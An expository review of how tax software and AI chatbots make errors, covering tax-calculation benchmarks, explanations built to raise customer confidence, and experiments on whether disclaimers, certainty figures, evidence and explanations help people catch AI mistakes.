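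The Busches argued that a feature or limitation of their software had led to an unnoticed error. The court agreed that people make honest mistakes and that not every mistake deserves a penalty. But the couple had not reviewed their return, which weakened their case, as the title of Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* indicates. Olsen, by contrast, had looked for his error but not found it. Making a serious effort to check therefore seems to matter more for the penalty than whether the check succeeds.

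These cases all involve people who entered something wrong or claimed something they should not have, so they are much less relevant to someone who answers every question correctly and gets a wrong result because of a badly written rule in the software. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues write that taxpayers are accountable for any errors caused by software bugs, and cite a 2013 decision, *Langley v. Commissioner*. But the sentence they quote from it is about the misuse of software, not about faulty software used properly. A taxpayer in that position would still owe the tax, but she would have a better argument against the penalty if she could prove that the fault existed. She would have to do so without seeing the code and without any help from *Langley*.

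*The TurboTax Defense*, a law article, argues that the courts have missed an opportunity to explain when relying on software is a good excuse. It recommends that the US Treasury publish detailed guidelines and suggests that the IRS consider offering to calculate people's tax for them, which would move that work, and perhaps some of the blame for errors, to the government.

Errors that cost the taxpayer money seldom reach a court. The IRS probably found the Busches' error automatically, by comparing their return with a document from another source, but a person who misses a credit because she never heard of it gets no letter about it. She gets feedback only on mistakes that lowered her tax, much as judges never learn whether a defendant they detained would have appeared for trial.

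### Confidence and catching errors

Intuit openly says that its explanations are meant to build customers' confidence. Wang writes that a lack of confidence is the main reason customers leave, and presents ExplainWhy as a remedy. Yu and colleagues describe its purpose as building "delight and confidence". This is a reasonable aim for a company whose customers are often anxious, and confidence does no harm when a return is correct, but it may stop customers from looking for an error when there is one.

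Yu and colleagues report that, in a limited deployment in 2015, ExplainWhy received a 77% "helpful" rating from 16 million customers. They don't explain whether all 16 million gave a rating or only had access to the feature. Calls to customer support about wage statements, one of the most common subjects, fell by 46%. The published results don't show whether the explanations answered people's questions or persuaded some people with a real problem not to call. Yu and colleagues also don't describe a comparison group, so other changes to the software that year could have contributed to the drop.

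Intuit has since started using Anthropic's model Claude to write the explanations, while its tax engine still does the calculation. Anthropic's *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes with federal tax explainers* reports higher helpfulness ratings and a larger share of customers who completed their federal return, but gives no figures for either. OCBC uses a language model in a similar way, but its model has to suggest why a pattern looks suspicious. Intuit's only has to describe a calculation with a definite answer, which is easier to check. Intuit says it tested thousands of examples and runs accuracy checks while customers use the feature. These checks can catch explanations that don't match the calculation, but they can't catch errors in how the engine applies tax law.

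Helpfulness ratings, fewer calls and completed returns are at best indirect evidence of confidence. None of these accounts reports how many customers found an error after reading an explanation, or how many accepted a wrong return because of one. Intuit could measure both by asking volunteers to check returns for invented taxpayers, like those Nina Olson used. Some volunteers would get a return with a missing child or a misplaced decimal point, some a return that applies a wrong rule, and some a correct return. Half of each group would see explanations. The correct returns would show whether explanations also make people change figures that were right.

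Intuit says it tells customers when it is important to review AI-generated content. But Claude's explanations appear during the final review, when customers see a summary of their return and have their last good chance to notice a mistake. According to Anthropic, these explanations are meant to help people understand the result and "feel assured their taxes were completed correctly".

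## Chatbots that answer tax questions

Tax software also includes chatbots that answer customers' questions in ordinary sentences. In March 2024, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested two new ones, TurboTax's Intuit Assist and H&R Block's AI Tax Assist. Steinhardt (2024), in *Tech Columnist*, reports that they were unhelpful or wrong as much as half of the time, while WNYC Studios says they failed on more than half of Fowler's questions. Language models have improved a lot since then, but they still make the kind of mistake that was hardest to spot in his test.

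### A daughter at college in another state

In one question, Fowler asked where a California family's daughter should file her taxes while going to college in Arizona. Shaw reports in *Do Not ‘Solely Rely’ on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate* that TurboTax's chatbot responded with general material about renters' credits, filing extensions and who counts as a full-time student. H&R Block's chatbot answered that she would have to file in both states. In fact, she has to file in Arizona only if she earns income there.

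Anyone could see that TurboTax's chatbot had not answered the question. H&R Block's answer was wrong but looked like a real one, and it might have been right for a student with a job on campus. To spot the error, a parent would need to know that Arizona taxes people who live elsewhere only on what they earn in Arizona, and that her daughter earned nothing there. She probably knew about her daughter's job but not about the rule. Adding the words "if she works in Arizona" would have been enough for her to see that the answer did not apply to her daughter.

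Accounting Today's *Intuit, H&R Block tax AIs critiqued on accuracy* gives two more examples, and again only one of the errors is easy to see. TurboTax's chatbot answered a question about a tax credit for a new air conditioner with information about educational expenses. H&R Block's chatbot wrongly said that cryptocurrency was subject to the wash sale rule, which stops investors from deducting a loss if they quickly buy the same investment back. A customer who believed the chatbot might have given up a deduction she was entitled to.

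H&R Block told Fowler that his questions lacked "specificity and clarity", and that its experts got more accurate answers when they rephrased the questions or asked them during the software's guided interview. That may well be true, but customers would need to know which facts matter. For example, a parent might not think to mention that her daughter had no job in Arizona unless she already knew that this affected the answer.

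Intuit said its chatbot had been searching an older help system first. After the company changed this, Fowler got many more correct answers, though about a quarter of the responses still included irrelevant information. Intuit and H&R Block both said they had not found a significant number of problems among real customers. H&R Block's staff monitor questions and feedback daily, which could reveal wrong answers if they check the chatbot's answers against tax law. Feedback alone would reveal few, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

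### What a fluent answer leaves out

In *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, Woock describes a similar 2026 test by the personal finance company NerdWallet. Three testers each asked the default versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity seven questions. Three of the questions were adapted from an official practice quiz for tax preparers and included all the necessary facts, and the chatbots did almost perfectly on them. They did worse on the four open-ended questions, where the testers gave some personal details only if the chatbot asked.

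One of the invented taxpayers was a 19-year-old student who lived on campus in Massachusetts and had a summer job in New York. The chatbots several times told users to file in the wrong state, and in one case mixed up which state had the college and which had the job. They also repeatedly assumed the user was filing as single, without mentioning other options. A sentence based on an assumption reads the same as one based on something the user said, so the user may not realize that a fact is missing.

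Outdated rules are just as hard to notice. Some answers gave a standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000, or offered an electric car credit that had already ended. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the newer figure was the wrong one. To calculate a health insurance credit for 2024, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash divided an income of $28,125 by a poverty line of $15,060 and got 186.75%. A user who checked the division would have found it correct, but the 2024 credit uses the previous year's poverty line, $14,580, so the percentage should have been about 193%.

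Nor would a calculator have caught an error by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It calculated the tax on an income of $26,000 for someone filing as head of household:

$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789

The sum is correct, but the IRS tells people with taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table. The table groups incomes into bands of $50 and gives the tax for the middle of each band. For incomes from $26,000 to $26,050, the table gives the tax on $26,025, which is $2,792.

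A difference of $3 hardly matters to the taxpayer, and Woock argues that tax software or an accountant would catch many of the larger errors before anyone filed a return. This is a good point about questions people ask while preparing a return, because they will have to enter the facts again in the software. The argument is weaker for decisions made earlier in the year. Someone who buys an electric car because a chatbot told her she would get a credit can't undo the purchase when she later learns from the software that she doesn't qualify.

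### From single answers to whole returns

The Star's *A word to the wise* describes a harder test, which The New York Times ran in March 2026. The Times asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to work out federal taxes for eight fictional taxpayers from TaxSlayer's training materials. On average, their figures for the refund or amount owed were off by more than $2,000. The average does not show how many returns were correct, and a few large errors could account for much of it. The most advanced models did better when the testers sorted every piece of information by tax form and uploaded the forms, but many taxpayers would not know which forms they need.

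Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers, to compare models more systematically. TaxCalcBench has 51 fairly simple federal returns and supplies all the facts, so it tests only the calculation. Bock and colleagues built it from test cases at their employer, Column Tax, which makes tax software. In 2025, they tested four models from Google and Anthropic without a tax engine.

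Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested newer models on TaxCalcBench cases for the 2025 tax year. Access to web search raised the share of returns completed correctly from 38% to 66% for OpenAI's GPT-6 and from 40% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the errors made without search may therefore have occurred because the models did not know that year's rules.

DAPLab's *TaxLab* describes a Columbia University benchmark that appeared in July 2026 under the name *TaxBench*. It tests nine models with 55 invented taxpayers. The models can read IRS guidance and fill in a workbook, but they must ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts, and the taxpayer answers only the question asked. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* tests 18 models on research questions for corporate tax departments, so its results are of little use for judging how models handle household returns. The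 models it tests can use a calculator, web search and a tool for looking up laws.

| Benchmark and best model | Help available | Completely correct | With credit for each correct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 32.4% of returns | 81.2% of lines |
| Han and colleagues: Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 40.0% of returns | 83.6% of lines |
| Han and colleagues: GPT-6 | Web search | 66.0% of returns | 88.6% of lines |
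| DAPLab: Claude Opus 5.5 for whole returns, Claude Fable 5.1 for fields | IRS guidance and a workbook | 64.0% of returns | 91.9% of fields |
| Vals AI: Claude Fable 5.1 | Web search, legal sources and a calculator | 49.2% of answers | 77.6%, by a weighted score |

A taxpayer needs the whole return to be right, so the percentages of fully correct returns matter more to her than the percentages of correct lines. They are lower, but still much higher than they would be if errors were scattered at random. If each line of a 20-line return had an independent 81% chance of being correct, fewer than 2% of returns would have no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32% of returns fully correct because its errors tended to occur together. A mistake near the top of a return carries through to the lines below it, which still add up, so the taxpayer gets no warning.

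A mistake in a single line can also make many returns wrong. In one test by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a tax program that got 91.4% of lines right but only 35.3% of returns, mainly because GPT-5.5 miscoded the line that calculates the refund. On its own, GPT-5.5 made most of its errors on figures that depend on long chains of earlier figures.

A tax return can show the correct refund and still contain errors. In DAPLab's tests, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 81.8% of returns, but no model filled in every checked field correctly on more than 64%. At least 17.8% of Fable's returns must therefore have had the right final result but a mistake in another field. A taxpayer who looked only at the refund would not notice these mistakes.

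Vals scores each answer against a list of points written by tax experts, about 24 on average. Some points are so important that missing one reduces the score to zero. Otherwise:

task score = share of weighted points earned × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of citations that are genuine)

An answer that earns 90% of the points but has real sources for only half of its citations scores 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%. A client who relied on that answer would be missing something without knowing what, even though the score looks respectable.

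A second chatbot might not help a user find what the first one missed. On a public example about tax credits in New York and California, 11 of the 18 models missed the same essential point. Longer answers are more complete but harder to check. The three most accurate models averaged more than 2,300 words per answer, about four times as many as the experts wrote. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers, averaging 956 words, but only 20.7% of them covered every required point.

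The reference answers can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes corrections to 27 of the 300 reference answers in another tax benchmark, enough to change a model's score by up to nine percentage points. Vals AI's *TaxEval*, an older set of short questions on which the best model scores 80.4%, also has a doubtful answer in its published example. The example gives $18,280 as the tax on a married man's investment income, including 28% of his $40,000 profit from selling an artwork. But 28% is only the maximum rate for such profits, and his income puts him in the 24% bracket. The correct total appears to be $16,680, so a model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong.

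### Whether a disclaimer makes people check

Both chatbots Fowler tested came with a disclaimer. TurboTax told customers that Intuit Assist "is still developing and will improve with your help", which does not mention errors. H&R Block was clearer and asked customers to "review all responses". In June 2024, Erin Collins, the US National Taxpayer Advocate, similarly warned taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated answers.

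*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research that bears on whether such warnings work. It focuses on chatbots that people reasonably take to speak for an organization, such as a company's customer service assistant. Experiments on these chatbots are rare, so most of the 18 studies it compares involve related tasks, such as using a language model to search for products or answer quiz questions.

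Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers often confuse. Scepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking, verification means comparing it with another source, and reliance means letting it affect a decision. By their count, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Most of these studies therefore cannot show whether people who followed a wrong answer never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and still missed the error.

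Some evidence suggests that people can become more sceptical without making better decisions. In one experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. In another, researchers recorded 77 people using a language model whose answers contained planted errors. Those who relied on the model too much often pasted whole paragraphs into their work, and sometimes accepted false information after hesitating over it.

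Two trials tested general warnings more directly. In one, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were about as likely to follow its diagnostic advice as students who did not see it. In the other, 400 people worked on logic problems and estimation tasks with advice from a language model. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures each reduced over-reliance in some cases, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

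None of these experiments involved a tax chatbot, so the exact effect of "please review all responses" is unknown. It probably does little, because it does not tell customers what to look for or give them anything to compare the answer with. A parent could reread the advice about filing in both states and still find nothing wrong with it. Higher stakes may make some people more careful. In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people said they checked answers more thoroughly for work or study than for everyday questions. But when they couldn't check an answer against another source, several relied on intuition, which is unreliable for state tax law.

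More specific information seems to work better. In a study of three tasks, people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. A tax chatbot could similarly warn that its answers about state taxes are often wrong, or that it has not asked where the student works. Blanchard and colleagues also found that people rely less on wrong answers when those answers cite sources, which make checking easier. But they found no study that compared risky subjects with safer ones, so it is unclear whether people would be more careful with a tax question than with one about opening hours.

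People can get poor results even from an accurate chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. The tax benchmarks also either leave out the user or simulate a taxpayer who knows every fact and answers correctly, so real customers could do considerably worse than the scores suggest.

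### Leaving the calculation to a tax engine

Developers can avoid many calculation errors by having other software apply the tax rules and using a language model to explain the results. Intuit does this, as the previous section described. The model can also turn a taxpayer's description of her situation into facts that the software can use.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested this with 100 invented cases and nine simplified sections of US tax law. The researchers used Prolog, a programming language in which people write rules and facts and the computer works out what follows from them. When GPT-5 translated only the facts into Prolog, the researchers also gave it five similar cases that people had already translated.

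| What GPT-5 did | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Translated both the law and the facts into Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Translated only the facts, using law that people had translated | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| The same, with an answer only if two attempts agreed | 84 | 6 | 10 |

The system gave no answer when the program failed to run, which is safer than guessing. Requiring the answers from two attempts to match prevented three more errors but also removed two correct answers. An older model, GPT-4.1, made no errors when the researchers accepted its answer only if its own calculation matched the Prolog program's result, but this left 53 of the 100 cases unanswered.

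Since the translated law was correct, the nine remaining errors must have come from the way GPT-5 translated the facts. For example, if a model records a separated couple as two single people, the engine will calculate the tax for two single people instead of the tax the couple owes.

Jurayj and colleagues estimate that the errors and refusals of the most accurate version would cost an average of $15.78 per case, far less than the $270 they take as the usual cost of filing. The five unanswered cases, at $270 each, account for $13.50 of that average. The nine errors add very little, partly because the formula assigns no cost to a mistake that understates someone's tax by less than $5,000. A taxpayer who later received a bill for $4,000 would probably consider the mistake costly.

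People had to translate the law by hand for this experiment, which would be a huge job for the whole tax code. Han and colleagues instead had language models write the tax program, then used sample returns to find and correct its mistakes. GPT-6's finished program got every test return for 2025 right, compared with 66% for GPT-6 with web search. This comparison is inexact because the paper describes 51 test returns, but its percentages for 2025 are consistent with 50 returns for the models working directly and 40 for the programs.

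A program that scores perfectly on the test returns may still be wrong for some taxpayers. The returns tested only about 73% of the program's branches, the paths it can take for different taxpayers. Han and colleagues compared 50 calculations by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference program and found six errors in Claude's version and one in the reference. The error in the reference gave some widowed taxpayers an amount of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

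A taxpayer is unlikely to find an error like that, but she can often correct a wrong fact if she sees it. Jurayj and colleagues point out that a logic program leaves a record of how it reached its answer. Few taxpayers can read Prolog, but the software could list the facts it used in plain language and mark any it had assumed. For the student in Arizona, the list might include "Income earned in Arizona: $500 (assumed)", and a parent who knew her daughter had no job there could correct it without knowing Arizona's tax rules.

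## AI verdicts shown with certainty, explanations or evidence

Some AI tools show users how certain the model is of an answer, why it gave that answer, or what evidence it used. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) combined all three in a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants. The participants declined to use most of the AI's wrong verdicts, and they most often based their decisions on the evidence. They also followed the AI more when it was more certain, although in this experiment its certainty was unrelated to whether it was right.

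### One claim, three explanations

Each participant judged eight claims from fact-checking websites, with up to five minutes for each. One claim was "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics." The screen showed the AI's verdict (true), its certainty (73%), an explanation, and two boxes that opened to show passages the AI had used as evidence. Participants chose "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". They then rated their confidence and ticked the information they had used.

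The verdict on tea bags was wrong. The first passage included the words "Yes, but not all tea bags", but only some groups saw this before opening the box.

| Group | Explanation of the tea-bag verdict |
|---|---|
| Verdict explanation (69 people) | Quoted the passage's statement that most brands use mesh bags containing plastic, but not the words "not all tea bags" |
| Uncertainty explanation (70 people) | Quoted "Yes, but not all tea bags" as a reason for the AI to be less certain |
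| No explanation (69 people) | Repeated the verdict and the 73% |

In an early version, participants decided whether the claim itself was true. The first three people to try it concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit. The new question makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who chose "Do more research" for the tea bags may have noticed the contradiction or may just have felt unsure.

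### Right and wrong verdicts

The researchers chose the claims so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. The table shows how often participants used them.

| Verdicts | All participants | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 73.4% | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong | 35.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| High certainty (67–78%) | 62.6% | 65.6% | 57.9% | 64.5% |
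| Low certainty (29–49%) | 46.5% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 43.8% |

Participants declined to use 64.3% of the wrong verdicts and 26.6% of the right ones. This is a good result for an AI that is wrong half the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, users with the same rates would stop about six errors in every 100 verdicts but make about 24 needless checks.

The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether the verdict was right or wrong. People who saw uncertainty explanations used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, so they may have been slightly more cautious in general. Some of them found these explanations contradictory or confusing.

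Participants used verdicts with high certainty 16 percentage points more often than those with low certainty. But each level had two right verdicts and two wrong ones, so the certainty could not help them tell right from wrong. The AI's most certain verdict, at 78%, wrongly rejected a claim that Lagan Valley is one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, although one of the AI's own passages called this a fair statement.

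The low figures could mislead people in another way. The AI correctly rejected, with 31% certainty, a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The instructions encouraged participants to read certainty as the chance that the verdict was correct, which would make the opposite true-or-false verdict more likely to be right. But the researchers had derived the certainty from how evenly the model spread its probabilities over the possible labels, including "not enough information", and this does not give the chance that the verdict is correct.

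### Evidence on the same screen

Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8% and the certainty in 31.0%. Almost two thirds opened both passages for every claim, and three people never opened any. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked links to sources about 7% to 28% of the time.

Convenience probably explains part of the difference, since the passages were short and opened on the same screen. Participants also had little else to do and had been told to use only the information provided. A customer asking about a refund might read less.

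Explanations reduced how much people read. 83% of the group without them opened every passage, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups. Reading less saves time if the explanation quotes the evidence fairly, but the verdict explanation for the tea bags left out the most important words. The group that saw verdict explanations used slightly more of the wrong verdicts than the group without explanations, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

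Every group could open the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how many errors people caught because of it. Participants also could not judge the evidence well. Both tea-bag passages came from companies advertising plastic-free tea bags, but the researchers did not name the sources and asked participants to assume they were reasonably reliable. Some people tried to guess how trustworthy a passage was and took statistics as a good sign.

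### When explanations helped, and when they only raised confidence

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation.

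| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation too | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In an experiment with 27 students, the AI's answer made them more accurate, but its explanation only made them more confident. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of their answers were correct both before and after they saw the explanation. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the explanation.

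The screen also showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, a rough average for two models with accuracies of 87.9% and 62.5%. The published percentages imply that when a student's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right only about 52% of the time. A model's overall accuracy includes easy cases that the user and the model both get right, so it can be a poor guide to how often the model is right when they disagree.

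In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups worked on similar puzzles. In the third, 80 students in four groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten in both experiments. To correct an error, students had to choose the right answer, not just reject the AI's.

| Task and what the students saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Errors corrected | Correct overall |
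|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students without the AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right. Every kind of AI help was significantly better than none, but the differences between the kinds were not significant. Students who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as those who read explanations, but the test comparing error correction across the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

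On the LSAT questions, students who read the language model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group and beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing only the AI's answer, about 16 from students following more right answers and 8 from correcting more errors. The paper also reports a significant difference in error correction, but it gives the same test result for correction as for accuracy. One of the two is probably a copying mistake, so the evidence on correction is weaker. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

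The researchers suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better than questions made of shapes. The explanations also differed in content. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model to justify its answer, but for the LSAT questions they asked it to comment on all four options, so a student could compare the arguments for the AI's choice and for another option. Covering all the options cannot be the whole reason, because the expert explanations also came from a set that covered the wrong options. The two experiments also used different models, so they do not show which difference mattered.

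### What a certainty figure can do

If certainty figures are calibrated, about 95 of every 100 verdicts marked 95% certain are right. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, 60 marked 95% certain and 40 marked 65%, and a user has time to check only 40. She checks those marked 65%, and each check reveals whether the verdict is right.

| Certainty shown | Verdicts | Errors if the figures are calibrated | Errors if certainty is unrelated to accuracy |
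|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| 65% | 40 | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 17 |

With calibrated certainty figures, she catches 14 of the 17 errors, or 82%, by checking 40 verdicts. If the figures are unrelated to accuracy, she catches about seven with the same number of checks, as she would by choosing verdicts at random. The AI is right 83% of the time in both cases, so she could not tell from its overall accuracy whether the figures are calibrated.

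Even with calibrated figures, she would miss the three errors marked 95%. She also couldn't work out the right answer from the figures alone. If she couldn't check anything and reversed all 40 of the less certain true-or-false verdicts, she would correct 14 errors and introduce 26 new ones.

A certainty figure that isn't calibrated can still help if higher certainty usually goes with more right answers. In the puzzle experiment, the model's probabilities were not adjusted to match how often it was right. The researchers tried a simple rule on the answers they had already collected. It accepted the AI's first choice if that was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have given 69.5% correct answers, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities. The researchers did not test it on new students.

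The LSAT probabilities came from asking the chatbot how confident it was in each option. They were less useful because it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the chatbot's answer.

Users may not be able to tell from explanations alone when a model's confidence is low. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) found that when people saw explanations without a confidence figure, their reliance on the model differed by less than two percentage points between high and low confidence.

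### People who resist a confident verdict

Users may also resist an AI verdict shown with high certainty. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether ten written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. A supposed AI had rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own ratings on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the AI was right 89% of the time and the others that it was right 54% of the time.

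The more confidently the accurate AI called an account a lie, the further people moved towards believing the account. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to the AI when it was more confident. On average, people moved 17 points away from the AI's verdict when it called an account a lie, but less than 3 points when it called one true.

The scale may explain part of this apparent rejection. A person who rates an account −20 differs by 25 points from an AI rating of −45 and by zero from an AI rating of −20, but she thinks the account is a lie in both cases. When Loconte and colleagues measured only the size of the difference, it did not vary with confidence for the accurate AI. Some of the apparent rejection may therefore be a preference for less extreme ratings.

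However, participants made the accurate AI's judgements worse. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen true account was rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. This happened 90% of the time with the accurate AI's ratings, but only 76% of the time with its users' ratings. For the inaccurate AI, the figures were 54% for the AI and 57% for its users, which was not a significant difference.

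The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so a very confident verdict was as likely to be wrong as a hesitant one, and ignoring the confidence would not have been a mistake. Departing from the AI's verdicts was a mistake, because the AI was right 89% of the time in a task where people usually do little better than chance. Participants who thought they were better at the task than the AI tended to move further from its ratings.

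The researchers also suggest that people are reluctant to call someone a liar. That can be sensible outside an experiment, where a false accusation may do more harm than a missed lie. In this experiment, participants received a fixed payment, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can express doubt in words instead of a percentage. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. In that experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

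Like the risk words that judges hear, "I'm not sure" has no fixed numerical meaning. It also helps only if the chatbot uses it mainly for answers that are likely to be wrong. In the example of 100 verdicts, hedging all 100 would be no more useful than a general disclaimer. Hedging only the 40 less certain verdicts would direct the user to the same 14 errors as a calibrated percentage, but would leave the three confident errors unhedged.

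### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to find out when people and AI do better together. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The paper expresses the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

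People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Explanations and displayed confidence did not significantly change this shortfall.

| What participants saw | Results pooled | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 |
| AI's confidence | 101 | −0.12 |
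| No confidence figure | 269 | −0.29 |

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
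|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the lie-detection study, where people did poorly and the accurate AI did well. It fits the LSAT result less well, because students who saw only the AI's answer scored below the AI, while a similar group shown explanations scored well above it.

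Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort studying explanations and confidence figures. Their evidence gives reason to doubt that adding an explanation will help by itself, but the effects of good and bad designs may cancel out in the average. The comparison is also mostly between different experiments, which varied in their tasks and participants as well as in whether they used explanations. The pooled results measure overall performance, which can stay the same even when people catch more or fewer errors.

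Loconte and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which also suggests that explanations may add no benefit beyond that of the AI's prediction. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues were more positive about answers that cite sources.

### Do explanations help only when people can check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that these averages are disappointing because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Describing how the model reached its answer is not enough, because a wrong answer can also have a clear and convincing description. The paper adds that for many tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

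*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested the effect of explanations using mazes. Following an AI's proposed route to see whether it goes through a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. The study found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. This supports Fok and Weld and contradicts the view that explanations never reduce over-reliance.

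The LSAT result supports them too, since students could check each comment against the question. In the lie-detection study, by contrast, readers had no independent facts against which to check a stranger's account of an operation, and a confidence figure did not supply any. The fraud analysts' lists of features were in between. The analysts could confirm that a value was correct, but they could not tell from this whether the payment was fraudulent.

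The fact-checking experiment supports Fok and Weld's argument less strongly than it first appears to, because it had no comparison group without evidence. People used the evidence heavily and declined most wrong verdicts, as the argument would predict, but they might have declined them without the evidence too.

In one of the earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues describe, answers with links to sources were associated with less over-reliance. Yet participants opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time, so most of them cannot have been checking the answers against the linked pages. Warren and colleagues suggest that the credibility of the sources may have mattered more than their contents. If so, an impressive source that doesn't support the answer could mislead people.

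How hard an answer is to check also depends on the user. A parent can check in a second whether her daughter had a job in Arizona, but might need an hour to check the state's tax rules. The argument is therefore hard to test if researchers decide that an answer was "verifiable" only after seeing that an explanation helped. A fairer test would first measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, then see whether the explanations that save the most time also lead people to catch the most errors.
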